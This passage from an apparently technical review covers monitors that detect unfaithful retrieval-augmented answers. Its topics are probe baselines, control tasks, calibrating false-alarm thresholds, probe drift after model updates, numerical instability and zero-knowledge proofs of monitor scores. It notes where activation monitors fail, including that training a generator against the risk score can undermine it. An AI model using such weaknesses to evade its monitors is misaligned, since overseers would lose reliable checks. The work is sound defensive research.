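Each model then answered the same question eight more times, and Wang counted the original answer as confident if all eight agreed with it. To save computing time, he ran this check on every wrong answer but only a sample of the correct ones, and adjusted the totals accordingly. Between 5% and 19% of all FinQA answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

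The probe was a logistic regression on the average hidden state of the answer at two-thirds of the model's depth. Its competitors were three scores from token log-probabilities and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Among the confident FinQA answers, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Best single confidence signal | Trained combination of signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
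|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The combination learned from the same labels as the probe, so training alone doesn't explain the probe's lead. Hidden states seem to contain information about errors that these confidence signals lack. Over all FinQA answers, the probe's lead over the combination is smaller, at 0.02 to 0.08. With Llama, measuring agreement among the eight extra answers gave 0.82, compared with the probe's 0.76, although it requires eight more generations. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen3's answers, choosing them by the probe would find 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for the combination and 20% for a random choice.

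The two probe columns show why this is weak evidence for a faithfulness monitor. The first probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it can predict that a question is likely to get a wrong answer but not whether a particular answer is supported. Yet this probe achieves most of the advantage, and reading the answer adds 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for Llama. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) likewise warns that problem difficulty, answer form and length all predict errors in reasoning, so a probe can score well using these alone.

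Wang also sorted the errors by type. The probe's lead over the combination was largest for sign errors (0.20 to 0.27), in which only the sign of the result was wrong, and for computation errors (0.17 to 0.20), in which the model found the right numbers but calculated wrongly. Selection errors, in which the model's reasoning leaves out a number it needed, are closer to misreading the evidence, and for these the lead was only 0.04 to 0.09.

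Wang's controls are better than most. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5, as expected. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3, which has learned nothing about language, still reached 0.625. It could only use surface features of the text, so that score is a fairer baseline than 0.5. On TAT-QA, the confident group contained only 44 to 74 errors, and two of the three estimated leads could be zero. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe was trained on one collection and tested on the other. Wang didn't compare the probe with detectors that check the answer's text against the filing, which would be the main competitors of a faithfulness monitor.

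### A test protocol

The first step is to run simple text baselines on the same rows as the monitor: the answer's length, the share of its words that appear in the evidence, the similarity of sentence embeddings, and an entailment model. If one of them matches the monitor's performance, the hidden states may add nothing. The word-overlap baseline is especially important for probes that give repeated text a low risk score, as the observer probe of O'Neill and colleagues did. Such a probe might also give a low score to the RAGTruth answer whose "20" and "32" weeks were copied from the wrong part of the source.

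The embedding baseline should be run twice, once on the answer alone and once on the answer with the evidence. It is impossible to tell from the answer alone whether a passage supports it, so a high AUROC in the first run means the baseline is relying on a shortcut such as style. A high AUROC in the second run may be legitimate, because a faithfulness check is supposed to compare the answer with the evidence. In that case the monitor may work well, but a text classifier would do the same job.

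An entailment model can be a hard baseline to beat. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the entailment model MiniCheck reached AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.987 on two versions of the ScientistQA collection when given the reference evidence. It beat the paper's own detector, which had no evidence. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck did far worse than the Grounding Probe, so a baseline result from one collection can't replace running the baseline on the rows used to test the score.

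The next test should use natural errors with human labels, to rule out the possibility that a monitor recognises only the traces of an editing procedure. The source of the labels may also matter. LUMINA did much better on HalluRAG than on RAGTruth, and Yeh and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote HalluRAG's questions and assigned its labels, which people then verified. Part of the difference might reflect how the two datasets were made.

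Training and test data must also come from different source documents. RAGTruth has six answers to every input. If the answers were split at random, with 80% for training, about 99.97% of the test answers would share an input with at least one training answer. A probe could then learn which passages tend to cause errors and recognise them in the test. RAGTruth's official split avoids this, but many other collections have no official split. On TAT-QA, where 1,138 questions share 278 documents, Wang found that a random split inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

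Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 70% on the random one would have a selectivity of 27 points, and much of its accuracy on the real task might come from memorising words.

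For a faithfulness monitor, a researcher can assign random labels to documents instead of words, giving all answers based on the same document the same label. If the probe predicts these labels better than chance on the test set, documents have leaked between the training and test sets. A second control shuffles the real labels among answers with the same task, the same generator and a similar length. Each group keeps its error rate, so the control probe can learn which groups have more errors, but not which answers within a group contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this design for positions in a reasoning trace, and probes trained on the real labels beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC with Llama and 0.26 with Qwen. The second control would be useful on RAGTruth, where some tasks have far more errors than others.

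Control tasks have known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which makes low selectivity hard to interpret. High selectivity doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If ChatGPT wrote all the unsupported answers, its style would predict the real labels but not the random ones.

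The most direct test of whether the score measures faithfulness is to change one fact the answer relies on in the evidence, while keeping the question and answer fixed. The model must then process the whole text again so that its hidden states can reflect the new passage. Because the answer is the same, its length, wording and style can't explain a change in the score. A second edit of equal size, to a fact the answer doesn't use, shows how much the score changes when any part of the passage is edited.

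*SELD* (2026) applies this idea to systems that shorten long contexts. It deletes either a key sentence or a control sentence of equal length and checks which deletion gets the higher score. Among cases from 2,414 questions in which the model's answer stayed the same, SELD's score was higher for the key deletion 82.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop in the answer's likelihood was larger for the key deletion only 53.9% of the time. A model can therefore repeat an answer with almost the same confidence after losing the sentence that supported it.

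A monitor needs separate tests for answers that the passage fails to support and answers that it contradicts. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question and answer with a sufficient passage and an insufficient one. For single-passage questions, a language model makes the insufficient version by deleting or blurring the key information and leaving most of the rest unchanged. *MedFabric* (2026) instead edits medical answers, changing a single token each time. Changed numbers were among the easier edits to detect, because the passage either contains the number or doesn't. Changing "with" to "without" was the hardest to detect. When retrieval returned the wrong passage, detectors had no relevant evidence to check the edits against, so results with ideal evidence will overstate how well detectors work with a real search system.

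### Crossing truth with support

True answers usually have support and false ones usually don't, so most collections can't distinguish a faithfulness monitor from a truth detector. A two-by-two test separates them by combining two answers with two passages. In this example, one passage gives 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year and the other is identical except that it gives 1925. The risk scores are invented to show what three ideal detectors would do:

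| Answer | Passage | True | Supported | Faithfulness monitor | Truth detector | Topic-similarity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1889 | 1925 | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1925 | 1889 | No | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1925 | 1925 | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Each answer and each passage appears once with support and once without, so neither text alone reveals the label. Over all four rows, the faithfulness monitor has an AUROC of 1 for support, while the truth detector and the topic-similarity detector have 0.5. On only the first and third rows, the truth detector would also have an AUROC of 1. Replacing the third row's passage in this pair with one about the Louvre would raise the topic-similarity detector's AUROC to 1 too.

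The second and fourth rows are the most informative pair. A faithfulness monitor gives the higher risk score to the true answer without support, while a truth detector gives it to the false answer with support. A real detector may respond to both missing support and falsehood. For example, one that scores the four rows 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 would separate the first and third rows perfectly but couldn't separate the second and fourth. Its average score rises by 0.4 when support is missing and by the same amount when the answer is false, so it responds equally to both.

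Such mixtures are likely, because truth directions also respond to context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models of 7 and 13 billion parameters a premise followed by a related statement. The probes' readings for the statement generally shifted with the premise, but they also shifted when the premise was irrelevant. One of the paper's error measures divides the shift caused by an irrelevant premise by the shift caused by a relevant one. If a supporting premise raises a statement's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.62, the error is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. A two-by-two test should therefore include an unrelated passage, which also exposes detectors that respond only to topic.

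Researchers can build the false but supported cases from counterfactual passages. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) took 912 sets of structured facts, made a fictional and a counterfactual version of each, and had models describe them in sentences. On a five-point scale, faithfulness was only 0.03 lower for fictional facts and 0.05 lower for counterfactual ones. With a second judge model, the counterfactual gap was 0.18. Because the size of the gap depends on the judge, the labels for this test should come from how the cases were built or from people.

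A plain log-probability score could produce the same pattern as the faithfulness monitor on the two-by-two test, because a model with "1925" in its context will probably give "1889" a low probability. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that hidden states are necessary, and the log-probability score should be run on the same four rows for comparison. The test also relies on teacher forcing, so it doesn't show whether the monitor can find errors in text the model generates itself.

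### What constructed data can establish

The two-by-two test would be almost impossible with natural errors, because models rarely produce all four combinations for the same question. Constructed data also needs less human labelling. Niu and colleagues needed two annotators for every response, whereas Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o make small changes to correct answers. When people checked 200 of these examples, they agreed with 94% of the labels. The editing also produces as many unsupported examples as faithful ones, while natural errors can be too scarce for precise results, as they were among GPT-4's responses in RAGTruth's test set.

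The main advantage of changing a single fact in the passage is that it isolates what caused the score to change. Two natural answers may differ in length, topic, difficulty and style, as well as in how well the passage supports them. If only one fact changes and the score rises much more than it does after an irrelevant edit, the changed fact caused the rise. This shows that the monitor is sensitive to this kind of mismatch, for this model and this kind of text. If the score doesn't rise when an edit changes "reduced mortality" to "had no effect on mortality", the monitor has a specific weakness, even if its AUROC on natural errors is high.

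Constructed data can't show what share of unsupported answers a monitor will catch in use. Suppose it catches 99% of changed dates but only 60% of answers that leave out a condition, such as an age limit for a drug. On a test set made entirely of changed dates, its recall would be 99%. If 80% of the deployed model's errors are missing conditions and the rest are wrong dates, its recall in use would be about 68%, even if it catches natural errors of each kind as often as constructed ones.

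## Setting an alarm threshold and keeping it valid in deployment

A monitor that ranks answers well still needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how often the deployed system makes mistakes and how many false alarms its operators can handle. A threshold that works at launch can stop working when the model, the documents or the serving software changes.

### Base rates

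Suppose a monitor catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Its results on 1,000 answers depend on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are unsupported:

| Base rate | Unsupported answers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 of 500 | 50 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 80 of 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 50 | 16 of 20 | 98 | 14% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one a reviewer reads about six false alarms for every real error. The general relationship between precision P and base rate π is

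P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) × (share of unsupported answers caught / share of faithful answers flagged)

Here the last ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. At a base rate of 1 in 50, catching every unsupported answer would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 80% of unsupported answers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. When errors are rare, precision therefore depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which is why the Grounding Probe had a low F1 on GPT-4's responses.

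In an extreme case from *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% at a base rate of 2%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged were good. By the formula above, a bad citation was only about twice as likely to be flagged as a good one.

Few operators publish the base rate of a deployed system. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for financial question answering in Korean, includes an estimate from a deployed RAG service. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, including 11 wrongful refusals, which aren't unsupported answers in the usual sense. This suggests a hallucination rate of 21.9% if the other flagged responses were similar. At that rate, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 69%.

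The base rate also changes what a probability score means. Suppose 70% of answers that score 0.7 are unsupported on RAGTruth's test set, where 34.9% of all answers are unsupported. If the base rate falls to 10% and nothing else changes, only 33% of answers with that score will be unsupported. Rathmayr and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.073 to 0.088 for their probes over the whole test set, but up to 0.121 on single tasks. They advise operators with a different base rate to set their own threshold.

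### Bounding the false-alarm rate

An operator can limit false alarms by setting the threshold from a sample of m answers that people have checked and found faithful. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest risk score in this sample and raise an alarm only when a new answer scores higher. Some future faithful answers will still set off the alarm.

To find out how many, let s be the score that exactly 5% of all faithful answers exceed. The false-alarm rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below s, which requires all m sampled answers to score below s. Each answer has a 95% chance of scoring below s, so the probability that all m do is 0.95^m. This first falls below 5% at m = 59, where it is 4.8%, so the operator needs at least 59 answers to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

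For other sample sizes, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This gives 4.25% for 69 answers and 12.2% for 23. Certifying a rate of 10% takes at least 29 answers, and certifying 1% takes 299.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more errors. With 100 faithful answers, the operator can use the second-highest score as the threshold and certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. That threshold is too low only if at most one of the 100 answers scores above s, which has a probability of 3.7%. With 372 answers, the operator can use the twelfth-highest score.

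*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between controlling a monitor's error rate on average over possible calibration samples and controlling it with high probability for the sample the operator has. The first guarantee is weaker but needs less data. If the threshold is the highest score among m faithful calibration answers, the average false-alarm rate is 1/(m + 1), so 19 answers are enough for an average of 5%. But the chance that a particular sample of 19 gives a rate above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. The second guarantee is therefore safer for an operator who calibrates once and relies on the result for months.

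### Four monitors with a fixed false-alarm budget

Gao applied the stronger rule to four tasks, with budgets of 5% and 10% for false alarms. The tasks were recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output (AgentDojo), and predicting whether a browser agent would fail (ST-WebAgentBench). None of them tests faithfulness, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same. The main activation probes gave these results:

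| Task | Calibration cases | AUROC | Caught / false alarms, 5% budget | Caught / false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first probe has the highest AUROC but misses half of the high-stakes requests at the 5% budget. With only 69 calibration cases, the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the test showed that a lower threshold would probably have stayed within the budget.

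On AgentDojo, the calibration cases gave a certified upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, and Gao concludes that the two sets differed.

On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 cases were too few to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%, so the method abstained by setting an infinite threshold. The monitor then never raises any alarm, so Gao rightly doesn't count its lack of false alarms as a success.

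AUROC was a poor guide to the best alarm, so operators should compare monitors by how many errors they catch within the budget. A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% budget. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well specifically where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse, so this training method isn't dependable.

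### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the faithful answers in the sample are independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment. RAGTruth has six responses to every input, so 60 faithful responses to ten inputs are much weaker evidence than 60 faithful responses to 60 different inputs. A hospital that calibrates on questions about drug doses and then opens the system to questions about surgery breaks the second assumption. LatentAudit's tests on new domains don't show whether its threshold would remain valid after such a change.

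The operator must also finish training the probe before calibrating it, and calibrate it on answers it was not trained on. A probe usually gives faithful answers from its training set lower scores than new faithful answers, so a threshold based on them would be too low. Wrong labels can make the threshold too high. If an annotator marks one unsupported answer as faithful, its high score may become the threshold, and the monitor will then miss most errors.

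Even when these assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all faithful answers. If a third of the answers are summaries, a 5% rate could combine 1% on questions with 13% on summaries. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7% reached 14.3% on tasks in the Slack messaging app. Guaranteeing a limit for each task requires a separate sample for each one.

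The threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per sentence or per answer. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per sentence. If false alarms are independent, a faithful answer with ten sentences has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one. In practice, sentences in the same answer are related, so the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. To limit false alarms per answer, an operator should calibrate on the highest sentence score in each faithful answer.

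### Probes after a model update

A probe learns a direction in one model's hidden states, and changing the model's weights can move that direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much this affects probes. He trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes, making 2,520 comparisons across different layers and training samples.

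The two main kinds of update were quantization and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additional matrices, which developers can keep separate or merge into the weights. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
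|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning hurt probes much more than quantization did. Losses in Duan's test also varied by task, reaching at least 0.05 in 57% of the comparisons for private information but only 8% of those for requests that a model should refuse.

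AUROC understated some of the loss in performance. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a small additional test, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to responses and by 0.030 for probes applied to prompts. This suggests that faithfulness monitors may be more vulnerable because they have to be applied to answers, although the test covered only 12 comparisons.

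Duan used information available before the update, such as the task, the layer, the type of update and the original probe's accuracy, to partly predict which probes would fail. When he left one type of update out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past losses. The advantage almost disappeared on a model absent from the training data (0.67 against 0.64), but this is a weak test because there were only two models. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not as a replacement for checking them.

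The damage was usually repairable. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but the old probe no longer read it correctly. Another repair, realignment, needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped states. Duan tested it in 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it repaired all 111. He used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, but recovery was often nearly complete. For example, the probes for private information reached 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment, compared with 0.855 before the update.

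*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage from larger updates. Tsatsos applied probes for unsafe requests from four base models to their chat versions and to versions trained on another model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only differences along its own direction, and the two groups may remain well separated there. Duan's most stable monitor also used XSTest, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither tested faithfulness, so an operator can't assume either outcome for a faithfulness probe.

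### Thresholds after a model update

A probe can keep its AUROC while its threshold fails, for example if a model update raises every score by the same amount. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this for probes that detect harmful prompts in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version.

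In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. Duan's criteria depend on AUROC, so they would not have revealed a problem with any of these probes. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, moving them all up by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

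Realignment doesn't reliably solve this problem. When Shire and Kim used ridge regression for the map, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which may change the spread of the scores. Resetting the threshold worked better. Shire and Kim ran harmless prompts, either stored or new, through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the first group of nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

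They also tested a quick check that uses the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' new scores to estimate the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. Across the layers of the first group of models, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It correctly passed 90% of the other cases.

This repair is harder to apply to faithfulness because the answers change along with the model. A harmless prompt keeps its label after an update, but an updated generator writes new answers, and its faithful answers may score differently from the stored ones. Stored answers are still useful for a quick check, but the new threshold should come from newly labelled answers. An observer's weights and probe can stay the same when the generator changes, though its threshold may still need to change if the new generator writes in a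 different style or makes different errors.

### Small numerical differences

Hidden states can change slightly even when the weights and the text do not. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a graphics card processes together. The size of the differences also depends on the number format, since 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

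In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri tested 768 probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the batch size and number format, then compared each probe's classifications of the same examples.

Only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the last token of the prompt, but 2.76% changed when they read the twentieth generated token. Most of this increase came from changes in the text. A rounding difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, after which the model continues with different words. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to a different twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

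Most of these changes did not show up in average accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and another 14 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but 28 users get a different result. The changes in Khatri's tests were also split almost evenly by direction, with 6,671 verdicts moving from the first class to the second and 6,813 moving the other way. To know whether the same answer would get the same verdict tomorrow, an operator must therefore compare verdicts one by one.

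With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri recommends that monitors of generated text either use software that gives the same result at every batch size or reprocess the finished text in a fixed way. An observer already reads finished text, so its verdicts on a given answer should be about as stable as those on prompts. But the two tasks were easy and the batches contained at most 16 requests. More verdicts would probably change on harder tasks, where more scores lie near the threshold.

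AUROC moved by at most 0.0005 in these tests, but Rathmayr and colleagues lost 0.02 to 0.16 AUROC when they accidentally mismatched their observer's precision. They don't report the formats, but some of their other probes used 4-bit weights, so the mismatch may have been larger than any that Khatri tested. An overfitted probe from early in development might also be more sensitive to a mismatch. An operator should test a change of format on the actual monitor before relying on Khatri's averages.

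### When to recalibrate

None of these studies tested a complete maintenance schedule for a faithfulness monitor, but together they suggest one. Before launch, the operator labels answers from the deployed system until there are at least 59 independent faithful ones for a 5% budget, or 299 for a 1% budget. The operator also keeps the questions, passages, answers and scores so that later versions can process the same texts. Certain events then call for a new check:

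| Event | Response before release |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or replacement of the model whose hidden states the probe reads | Test the ranking on labelled answers, retrain or realign the probe if necessary, then set a new threshold |
| New generator with the same observer | Label answers from the new generator and set a new threshold |
| New number format, quantization method, graphics card or serving software | Score the stored answers again and compare individual verdicts as well as the false-alarm rate |
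| New system prompt, document collection or type of question | Label a new sample and test both the ranking and the threshold |

If developers train the generator to lower its risk score, they need to test the monitor again from scratch, because that training can make the score a less reliable sign of unfaithful answers.

Some changes happen without a planned update, for example when users start asking different questions. Tracking the share of answers that the monitor flags each day can help detect these changes without labels. In the example with a base rate of 1 in 10, the monitor flags 17% of answers. A rise to 25% could mean more unsupported answers or more false alarms, so people would need to label a sample to find out which.

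A monthly check of randomly chosen answers can catch changes that leave the flagged share the same. The sample must include answers that the monitor didn't flag, because any errors it missed are among them. If a tenth of answers are unsupported, finding 59 faithful ones takes about 66 labels. Measuring how many errors the monitor catches takes more labels. At a base rate of 1 in 50, finding 59 unsupported answers takes about 2,950, so operators may have to spread the labeling over many months or add constructed examples.

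Frequent recalibration also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each new threshold has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its false-alarm budget, so over 12 independent monthly calibrations, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its budget can reach 46%. The operator can keep this chance below 5% for the whole year by limiting each month's chance to a twelfth of 5%, or about 0.42%. For a false-alarm budget of 5%, this raises the minimum number of faithful answers needed each month from 59 to 107.

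## Proving that the score was computed correctly

When a hospital reports that an answer passed its monitor, a regulator has to trust the hospital's calculation. The hospital could share the hidden states and the matrix that LatentAudit applies to them so that the regulator can repeat the calculation, but both may be confidential. A zero-knowledge proof is a short certificate that a stated calculation is correct, and it doesn't reveal the private inputs. Yu and colleagues propose one as an optional layer of LatentAudit. They report that producing the proof takes about 12 ms, which is hard to reconcile with measured times for circuits of the size they describe.

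### The statement, the witness and the check

Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ZKProphet*, describe a zero-knowledge proof as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover computes a public function of a public input and a private input, called the witness, and convinces the verifier that the result is correct. Here the hospital is the prover and the regulator is the verifier:

| Part | In LatentAudit |
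|---|---|
| Statement | "I know vectors a and v and a matrix M such that (a − v)ᵀM(a − v) ≤ τ²" |
| Public inputs | The threshold τ, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the generation record, and an audit number |
| Witness | The answer vector a, the evidence vector v and the inverse covariance matrix M |
| Proof | Three points on an elliptic curve, less than 200 bytes in total |
| Check | One equation, which takes under 1 ms |

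The last two rows apply to Groth16, a widely used proof system from 2016. The statement compares the squared distance with the squared threshold because a square root is awkward to prove. This gives the same result as comparing the original values, since neither is negative. The check always succeeds if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, and a prover has a negligible chance of passing if no witness satisfies the statement.

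Groth16 needs the calculation as a circuit, which is a list of constraints. Each constraint multiplies one weighted sum of variables by another and sets the result equal to a third. Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues (2025), in *Bionetta*, give the example y = x₁³ + x₂², which takes three constraints:

t₁ = x₁ · x₁  
t₂ = t₁ · x₁  
y − t₂ = x₂ · x₂

Only multiplying two unknowns needs its own constraint, because additions and multiplications by known constants fit inside the weighted sums.

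The proof can be short because Groth16 combines all the constraints into a single polynomial identity, which holds only if every constraint does. It then tests the identity at one secret point. Two different polynomials of degree n agree at no more than n points, and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so a false identity would almost certainly fail. The participants in a setup procedure publish an encoded form of the secret point and several other secret numbers. They must then destroy the originals, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

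If A, B and C are the three points of the proof, the verifier checks

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(P, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here α, β, γ and δ stand for encoded values from the setup, and P combines the public inputs. The function e is a pairing, which lets the verifier check a product of hidden numbers without seeing them. *zkSAS* (2026), which applies Groth16 to radio licensing, notes that the computation needed for this check depends slightly on the number of public inputs but not on the size of the circuit.

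### Rounding to whole numbers

A circuit works only with whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a 254-bit prime, and any result outside this range wraps around. LatentAudit therefore multiplies each value by 2ᵏ and rounds the result. With k = 16, for example, 0.37 becomes 24,248 and −0.37 becomes p − 24,248.

In a two-dimensional example with k = 4, and therefore a scale of 16, the answer vector is (0.9, 2.1) and the evidence vector is (0.4, 0.7). M is diagonal, with entries 0.25 and 4. The gap between the vectors is (0.5, 1.4), so the exact squared distance is 0.25 × 0.5² + 4 × 1.4² = 7.9025.

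After rounding, the vectors are (14, 34) and (6, 11), the gap is (8, 23) and the diagonal of M is (4, 64). The circuit computes 4 × 8² + 64 × 23² = 34,112. Each term multiplies three scaled numbers (the gap twice and the matrix once), so the result is too large by a factor of 16³ = 4,096. Dividing by that factor gives 8.33 instead of 7.90.

The squared threshold needs the same scale. If τ is 2.85, then τ² is 8.12 and the scaled value is 33,270. The exact distance passes, but the rounded one fails because 34,112 is larger than 33,270.

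The inequality in Yu and colleagues' paper appears to omit this adjustment. Its left side multiplies three scaled numbers, but its right side squares one scaled threshold. In the example, the circuit would compare 34,112 with 46² = 2,116. With k = 16, the right side would be too small by a factor of 65,536, and almost every answer would fail. The software presumably includes the adjustment, since the reported accuracy would otherwise be impossible.

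The growing scale is harmless for a formula this short. With k = 16, the result has 48 fractional bits, leaving about 200 bits for the integer part. Neural networks with many layers require many more multiplications, so Zakharov and colleagues have to cut the extra bits between layers.

### Precision and the safety margin

Yu and colleagues report that 16-bit rounding preserves 99.8% of LatentAudit's AUROC and 32-bit rounding preserves all of it. This is plausible, because when Zakharov and colleagues ran whole neural networks through their circuits, the largest relative error was about 0.5% with 15 bits and 0.004% with 30. The 8-bit result is less clear, because Yu and colleagues list it both as 82.4% of the original AUROC and as a loss of 11.8%, but 82.4% would be a loss of 17.6%.

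AUROC also doesn't show how many individual verdicts change. To protect against wrong passes, Yu and colleagues subtract a safety margin from the circuit's threshold. An answer whose exact distance is slightly above the original threshold should then fail even after rounding. As a result, the circuit also rejects some answers just below the original threshold.

The largest rounding error they observed at 16 bits was about 0.04. They conclude that no risky answer will pass because of rounding, but a maximum over tested answers can't guarantee this for future ones. In their worst-case formula, the error is proportional to d · 2⁻ᵏ · λₘₐₓ, where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of M. The formula omits a constant factor and the length of the gap a − v, although longer gaps amplify rounding errors in the matrix. An operator would need the constant and the gap length to calculate a safe margin.

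Rounding is probably a minor source of error, since the largest rounding error is smaller than the standard deviation of the PubMedQA threshold across resampled calibration sets.

### Comparing numbers that have no order

Constraints can express only equality, so checking that one number is at most another takes an extra step. Numbers modulo a prime also have no order consistent with their arithmetic. With p = 97, for example, 5 − 8 gives 94, which could mean either 94 or −3.

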